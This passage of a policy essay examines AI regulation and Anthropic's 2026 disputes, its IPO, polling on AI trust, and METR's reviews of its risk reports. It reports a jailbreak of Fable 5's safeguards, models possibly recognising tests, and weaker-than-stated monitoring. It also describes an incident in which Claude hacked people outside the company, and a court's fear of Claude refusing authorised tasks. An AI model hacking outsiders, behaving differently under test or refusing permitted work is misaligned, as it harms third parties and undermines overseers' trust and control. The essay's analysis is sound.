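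If the American model is ready in April and officials block it, criminals have to wait until July for the Chinese one. Defenders gain three months, which could be enough to repair the most widely used programs. If the American model is ready in August, blocking it achieves almost nothing, because criminals can already download the Chinese one. American businesses that want an open model would probably use the Chinese one too, and its developer would gain customers and influence.

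The law is therefore most useful against an American open model that is ahead of every foreign one. Such models have been unusual recently, because most of the best open models are Chinese. Officials could review a blocked model again whenever a comparable one appears abroad. They would need a strict standard for what counts as comparable, because otherwise developers could use each release to justify the next.

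The United States could also try to restrict the Chinese weights, but its usual tools are poorly suited to them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic responded to June's export-control order by switching off its two models for everyone, because it could not check every user's nationality. Nobody can switch off published weights, and Khawam thinks export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June order even helped Chinese developers of open models by making American ones look unreliable.

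Washington has so far not banned Chinese open-weight models. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. By mid-October it had not done so over open models or distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Disclosure might embarrass some businesses into switching models, but it would not stop criminals from using copies they had already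 downloaded.

China's own policy could matter more than any of these measures. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping praised openness in a July speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. If China kept its most capable models closed, American authority to block open releases would protect defenders for much longer. If it did not, American rules could still control what happens inside American companies, but they would mostly just delay misuse for the few months before a comparable Chinese model appeared.

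## What a developer loses and gains by standing apart

A developer that is stricter than its competitors bears the losses immediately, while much of the benefit goes to the public. In 2026 Anthropic lost the Defense Department as a customer and spent nearly three weeks without its two best models. It also completed the largest stock market listing in history. These events are a useful test of whether a company can afford to stand apart, though much of what happened had little to do with Anthropic's views on regulation.

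### The dispute with the Defense Department

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar ones. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Amodei refused on the 26th.

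Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be essential, but current models were too unreliable to control them. He objected to domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

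Hours before Amodei published the statement, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on social media that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the news site Common Dreams. The two sides described much the same limits but disagreed about who should set them. Under "any lawful use", the department could buy those records, because the law allowed it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei accepted that the department could do so.

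President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers but found the broader measures "illegal and baseless", according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after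 calling it a threat.

The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September it upheld the designation by two to one. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases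 since 2018.

**Competitors and users.** xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's ban. Altman said it preserved limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he soon admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and renegotiated the surveillance clause. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. The appeal brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in April lists OpenAI employees among its supporters, and Industry Trade Associations (2026) also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Other suppliers had an interest in the outcome because the government could use the same label against them.

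Consumers reacted quickly. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. A weekend's downloads are weak evidence of how many people kept using Claude or paid for it.

The contract's $200 million ceiling is about 1.2% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because many large American companies do some military work. Anthropic's finance chief told the California court in March that the government's measures could cost several billion dollars in 2026. Lin blocked the wider ban that month. By April, according to MeriTalk, contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work, and other agencies could keep buying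 it. Anthropic could withstand the punishment for its refusal partly because a court limited it. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might have gone out of business before any judge ruled.

### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department with an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the method and reported that people could use it to find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.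 Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but the letter contained no evidence against its account.

The company complied and disabled both models for all customers. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, and the models returned the next day (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

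Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models, so its direct revenue loss was probably modest. The damage to its reputation as a reliable supplier may last longer. On 15 June the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). In the same article, the cloud analyst David Linthicum predicted a quick settlement followed by another clash within weeks, and thought such unpredictable intervention would discourage research.

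### What the government was reacting to

The Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use Claude, and the Commerce Department objected to what it thought people could make Fable 5 do. Neither was responding to Anthropic's requests for stricter laws. A developer that opposed all regulation but sold the same model might have received the same letter in June.

OpenAI is a rough comparison. It had accepted the Pentagon's terms and opposed a government veto over releases, yet the October analysis in Lawfare found that officials also asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Officials seem to intervene when a model is capable enough, whatever its developer says about regulation. They did treat OpenAI more gently, with a request before release, while Anthropic got an order that took effect at once. Hostility towards Anthropic could explain the difference, but so could timing, since Fable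 5 was already on sale.

There is better evidence that public criticism can harm a developer. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, though the company's criticism concerned military uses of AI rather than safety legislation. Harm from lobbying for stricter laws is harder to find. David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture embarrassed Anthropic, but no agency cancelled a contract because of SB 53.

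| Anthropic's choice or event | Main cause | Visible cost | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Limits on use | Exclusion from Defense Department work | New users and support from other companies' staff |
| June withdrawal | Fears about capability | Two models offline for nearly three weeks | None apparent |
| Cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party | Company policy | Several hundred million dollars in revenue, by its own account | Less help for Chinese competitors |
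| Keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days | Safeguard against misuse | Lost or unhappy customers | Faster detection of jailbreaks |
| Delaying its next training run | Voluntary restraint | About six weeks | Time for security and alignment work |

The data policy is an unusually direct example of a safeguard that costs sales. Anthropic keeps the records to study attempts to get around Fable's defences, and it admits this has "real costs for us with customers". A business that handles confidential files can easily choose a competitor that deletes them sooner.

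### Revenue and market share

Anthropic's strict reputation has not stopped it from growing. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that the company received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%. Menlo has an interest in a flattering figure, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June, after the Pentagon dispute, and credited its early focus on business customers. That focus would probably have helped a company with different politics too, although some businesses may prefer a supplier known for caution.

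Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. He thinks the company struggled compared with OpenAI, and blames weaker models, a strong new one from OpenAI and Fable's data policy. Only the data policy resulted from caution, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it hurt the company.

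OpenAI gained ground in that quarter while taking a less strict position on military use and government blocking power, but Anthropic had gained ground over the previous two years with a stricter position. Customers evidently care much more about which model currently works best than about its developer's view of federal law.

### The share-offering filing

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns in the filing that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection. It also says that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole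 industry, could cover a catastrophic accident.

Anthropic told investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers considered a backlash plausible, but not how likely they thought it was.

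Political trouble did not put investors off. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each but priced them at $83 (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). The offering raised $81.34 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *阿莫迪* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese profile of Amodei. Buyers had read the warnings and still paid more than the expected range, so they evidently thought the business was worth the political trouble, though they might have paid even more for the same company without that trouble.

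### Why one day's share price shows little

*Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported a sharp rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles for legislation. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that investors welcomed regulation, or at least did not fear it.

To test this, a researcher would first remove the part of the rise that the wider market explains:

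unexplained return = share's return − (β × market's return)

Here β measures how strongly the share price usually moves with the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's shares rose 8% on a day when the market rose 1%, and that β is 2. The market's rise would explain 2% of return, leaving 6% unexplained. If the unexplained daily returns have a standard deviation of 5%, they would be at least that large, up or down, on almost one day in four even without important news.

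Researchers normally estimate β and the usual daily movement from several months of trading. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, one of them shortened by a holiday, and the prices of newly listed shares are especially erratic.

Even a large and unusual rise would be hard to interpret. The essay also announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run, and OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety checks the same day. An investor could have bought because new rules might burden smaller competitors, because a slower race would reduce spending, or because Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything. A fall would have been just as ambiguous. A study of many regulatory announcements across several listed developers would be more informative, but most frontier developers are private or small parts of large companies.

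### Recruiting and keeping staff

The best evidence that standing apart benefits a developer comes from recruitment, though much of it predates 2026. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. These findings fit Amodei's account of candidates who chose Anthropic for its practices. But the company was also growing quickly, and employees whose shares keep rising in value have another good reason to stay.

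People who join because of a company's principles may also leave because of them. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with his concerns. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. Few companies would let a senior employee say this weeks before a share offering, but Hubinger kept his job. OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety employees, though the circumstances may differ.

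On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

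Six days later it paused general releases of new frontier models. Employee pressure may have contributed, although the timing alone doesn't prove that. The same worries were common at OpenAI, so Anthropic's stricter position had not reassured its staff much more than OpenAI's position had reassured OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic is also losing outside supporters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" with the safety movement that helped create the company. A developer that presents itself as more responsible than its peers invites people to judge it by its own standard, and the October draft bill was easy to criticize by that standard. xAI has published a weaker safety framework but caused less disappointment, because fewer people expected better.

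### A public benefit charter on the stock market

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

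The charter lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't set how much weight to give each of the three interests they must balance. A board could claim to have balanced them whether it delayed a profitable model or rushed it out. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over that balance, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not use the charter against the company. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, yet it accepted the Pentagon's terms that Anthropic refused, so the legal form evidently leaves most of the choice to management.

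Control of Anthropic's board is more unusual.

| Who votes | What they control |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders | A minority of those votes |

Outside investors therefore cannot vote Amodei out for spending too much or too little on safety. The trust could in principle remove him for either reason, but Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees can together overrule it, and he considers it a good governance body rather than one designed for AI safety.

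Investors can still influence the company through its need for money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It must grow very quickly or keep raising capital to pay for the rest, and both become harder if customers or investors lose confidence. The value of employees' pay also depends on the share price, so even staff who joined for the mission lose money when a delay lowers the price.

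In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's main business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to fall behind competitors if it doesn't. Yet a month later Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on that process. The two positions are compatible if the limit applies to everyone, and Mowshowitz notes that in the filing Anthropic supports most forms of pacing only across the whole industry. But a public company that has told investors its future depends on self-improving AI will find it awkward to stop that work alone.

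However, investors do not always want speed. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not appeal to them. Some shareholders might welcome a shared slowdown because it could raise the leading developers' profits. They would have much less reason to support a slowdown by Anthropic while OpenAI and Google kept going.

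Within eleven days of going public, Anthropic took two steps alone, the 14-day wait and the training delay. Both went beyond the caution of its prospectus, so the stock market has not yet prevented unilateral restraint. But both were short, and the company took them with fresh capital and a rising share price. A six-month delay after a bad quarter, with a competitor's better model already on sale, would be a much harder test of the charter.

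## Whether backing regulation earns public trust

Investors could read the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus and decide what the company was worth to them. Voters and legislators have a harder judgement to make, because few of them will ever see how a developer works internally, and they have to judge it partly by the laws it asks for. A company's support for a law is a reason to trust the company only if a less sincere one would probably not have supported the law.

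### When support should change an observer's mind

Economists use the term "costly signal" for an action that shows commitment because an insincere actor would find it too burdensome. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. A degree can reveal ability even if students learn nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to earn.

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere, meaning that it would accept real losses to prevent a catastrophe, or insincere. The developer then backs a bill that 80% of sincere developers and 60% of insincere ones would back, perhaps because the bill is popular and requires little. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the developer is sincere becomes:

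(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%

The observer has learned very little. Now suppose the developer backs a more expensive bill, which 60% of sincere developers and only 10% of insincere ones would back:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%

The table adds an observer who starts out sceptical, and shows what happens if the developer refuses.

| | Support, starting from 50% | Support, starting from 20% | Refusal, starting from 50% |
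|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap bill | 57% | 25% | 33% |
| Costly bill | 86% | 60% | 31% |

A developer gains 7 points of belief by backing the undemanding bill and loses 17 by refusing to. Every developer therefore has a reason to endorse a popular, undemanding bill whatever it privately thinks, and the more developers do so, the less people can learn from each endorsement.

Backing a costly bill is evidence of sincerity only if the cost deters insincere developers more than sincere ones. If half of the insincere developers backed the bill because they expected it to shut out a competitor, a developer's support would raise the observer's belief in its sincerity only to 55%.

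Repeated endorsements can also mislead. If a developer endorsed ten bills that required little of it, and each endorsement were independent evidence, an observer's confidence that the developer is sincere would rise from 50% to 95%. But one lobbying strategy may produce all ten, in which case the observer's confidence should stay close to the 57% that a single endorsement justifies. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. It helps to ask what an insincere developer would have done in the same position.

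### Two lists about Anthropic

In October, Encode's Nathan Calvin listed things Anthropic had done over the previous year that fitted badly with its warnings. Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Amodei's list includes Anthropic's work on SB 53, its strict safeguards against biological misuse, its delay of Mythos, its clash with the Defense Department, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies and a recent 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. He says the company backed SB 53 when regulation was very unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. Regulation was certainly unpopular in the White House, but polls from that year show that the public wanted more of it. The law's demands were modest, but Anthropic's support is more informative than they would suggest,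 because it was politically risky and because OpenAI was looking for a way around the law at the time.

Some of the other measures are expensive but are weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a dangerous model. A company that mainly wanted to beat its Chinese competitors might also have turned away Chinese customers. The stock contribution shows generosity, but a generous company can still release a model too early. Strict biological safeguards are better evidence, because they turn away some legitimate scientists and a careless developer would probably settle for weaker safeguards.

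Calvin's list begins with ordinary business decisions, such as an in-house chip team and deals for $500 billion of computing power. These are weak evidence against Anthropic, because a sincere developer would also need chips to stay at the frontier. Amodei makes a similar point and adds that these decisions came before his call for pacing.

Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding about models it uses only internally. Anthropic chose not to put its promises about those models in that document, where California could enforce them, although doing so would have sent a strong signal. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. The draft bill that leaked in October was a better test of Anthropic's sincerity than any essay, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled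 it and some other matters better.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the measures Amodei lists required substantial sacrifices, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. If so, those measures are weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because an insincere company would have had to take them too.

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg used the signing of the White House accord to stress the need for public confidence in the technology. But signing the accord is little evidence that a company deserves that confidence, because companies as different as Anthropic and xAI signed it.

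### What Americans tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules for AI and distrust the people who run AI companies. Pew Research Center and Gallup published detailed surveys in 2025. The most useful recent surveys are *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Quinnipiac University Poll, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

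| Survey | Respondents and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew | The same | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or none |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April and May 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or cut rules to develop it faster | 80% keep rules, 9% go faster |
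| Quinnipiac | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Quinnipiac | The same | Require developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Navigator Research | Americans, 1 to 5 October 2026 | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |

The questions differ too much to show a trend across pollsters, but Navigator Research found that support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%), independents (56%) and people who said they loved AI (57%) wanted more. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports similar results from a University of Southern California survey, which found distrust of big technology companies in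 both parties.

A developer that asks for regulation is therefore asking for something most voters already want, but they may not want the developer's help in designing it. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and 21% AI companies.

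People also doubt the government that would do the regulating. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on a September survey, describes little confidence in either party to manage AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults in the same survey wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) adds that a majority disapproved of the president's record on AI, and that many people trusted neither party on the subject or were unsure. These doubts may be why independent experts came first, and they also mean that a developer cannot expect to earn trust simply by asking for government oversight.

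### Figures on individual companies

Pollsters ask about AI companies as a group much more often than about individual companies. The best comparison is an August 2026 poll in which CNBC and Generation Lab named nine executives and asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?"

*Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted CEO in the survey, at only 35%. Distrust was higher for Altman (69%), Musk (70%) and Zuckerberg (71%), and highest for Palantir's Alex Karp (81%). According to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026), about three in four respondents did not trust Amodei, which ranked him below Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg.

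By August, Amodei had asked Congress to let the government block his own company's models, while Zuckerberg opposed even a fixed review period, so this result seems to count against the idea that calling for strict laws wins public trust. It is a poor test, though, because Amodei is much less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg, and people who had never heard of him may have picked "don't trust" by default. Older Americans might also answer differently, and nobody knows how Amodei would have scored if he had never mentioned regulation.

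The young people in this survey did agree with him about self-regulation. Three quarters wanted the federal government or independent experts, rather than the companies, to regulate AI, according to 凤凰网's *美媒最新调查：年轻人陷AI焦虑，45%恐失业，60%喊停数据中心* (2026), a Chinese report on the poll. Only 8% wanted no regulation.

The big AI companies are also unpopular in Britain, where about three in five people dislike them (Hale 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. AI developers still have some reputation to lose, which gives them a reason to care how the public sees their lobbying.

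### Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interests

An experiment can separate the effect of a company's request for regulation from the effect of everything else people know about the company. The closest well-known studies are about other speakers and industries.

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an argument that supposedly came from either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded few students when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Readers evidently gave him credit for arguing against his own interests. A developer that asks for regulation could benefit in the same way, but only if people believe the regulation would hurt it. People who have heard developers accused of regulatory capture may assume the regulation would help it instead.

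A company's stated motives also affect whether people trust it. Gerdien de Vries and colleagues (2015) told participants about an energy company that was investing in environmental measures. Participants suspected the company of greenwashing more when it gave environmental reasons than when it gave financial ones. If the same is true of AI developers, a developer might be more convincing by saying openly how a law would help its business and then arguing that the law was right anyway.

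A third line of research suggests a risk for Anthropic's strategy. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) found that modest voluntary steps by an industry could reduce support for government regulation. In the same way, a developer that voluntarily adopts safeguards to show that a law is workable might persuade some people that the law is unnecessary.

None of these three studies involved an AI developer. Each measured reactions to a short message, whereas people's opinions of Anthropic or Meta come from years of news and from using their products. The surge in Claude downloads after the Defense Department dispute suggests that some consumers reward a company for taking a stand, but the dispute was about surveillance and weapons. A researcher could test the question directly by showing people the same AI bill with and without a developer's endorsement, then asking separately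 whether they trust the developer and whether they support the bill.

### Whether Anthropic deserves trust

Public trust in a company is different from its trustworthiness, because people may distrust a careful developer or trust a careless one. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. Polls cannot show whether trust is well placed. That requires comparing a company's claims with its records, as the evaluator METR has done at Anthropic several times in 2026.

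The first of these reviews covered Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models would automate AI research with catastrophic results. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but relied on other evidence because it thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument about loss of control. Anthropic claims that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about will do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that its monitoring and other defences would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. The company lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

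Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

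Reassurance based on a model's weakness fades as models improve, and Anthropic has released a stronger model since July. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, so they could not check whether it was accurate or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither.

METR soon had better access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), from 15 October six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. On 5 November, METR published its findings on automated research.

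METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could also compare the public report with the private one. In public, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement, though not false, left out uncertainty that legislators would have wanted to know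 about, since it concerned the danger Amodei was asking them to regulate.

Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, but it could redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders still cannot check it. METR was free to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

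Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, because a public guide to faster AI research would worsen the race between AI developers, but withholding commercially valuable information also benefits Anthropic. Readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered. They also have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed, and METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

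Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that developers' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator is too friendly. By that standard, the November assessment was only a partial success.

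Public confidence in Anthropic therefore depends partly on METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

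This is a serious weakness, although METR has not behaved like a captured auditor. It criticised the reasoning in both of Anthropic's risk reports, suggested that the company might have passed its own warning threshold, and told readers how much evidence they were missing. A second evaluator with no such ties could read the redacted material and say whether it reached the same conclusions, without revealing anything to competitors. Anthropic would currently have to agree to this.

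### Are the warnings marketing?

When Amodei asked for blocking power in June, Axios expected critics to accuse him of using frightening scenarios "as a marketing ploy". The accusation is easy to understand, because the ability to find flaws in every major operating system makes a model sound dangerous and also gives a bank's security team a reason to buy it.

A warning can be good marketing and still be true. Yoshua Bengio has no frontier model to sell and is at least as worried as Amodei, so commercial interest cannot be the only reason people warn about AI. Warnings that make a developer look incompetent are more informative, since they do not help it sell anything. Anthropic's August report contains several, which Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They include a production training run in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and a case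 of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz counts such voluntary disclosures in Anthropic's favour, provided that it has not held back anything worse.

Anthropic has also played down an embarrassing incident. After Claude hacked people outside the company, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the events were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position. Ordinary self-protection explains the letter better than fearmongering or full candor does, because a company trying to spread fear would have emphasized the incident and a fully candid one would not have rushed to excuse it.

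The effect of warnings on the public is harder to determine. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 21% in early October. Amodei's essay came out in September, but there was also a great deal of news about AI agents misbehaving during this period, so the warnings may have added little. Favourable opinion of AI rose slightly over the last month of the period, from 42% to 46%. People seem to have become more concerned about AI policy without turning against the technology.

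There is little sign that the warnings made people trust those who gave them. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Asked what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A developer that warns of the same danger and then delays its next model by six weeks is doing much less than that 30% wanted.
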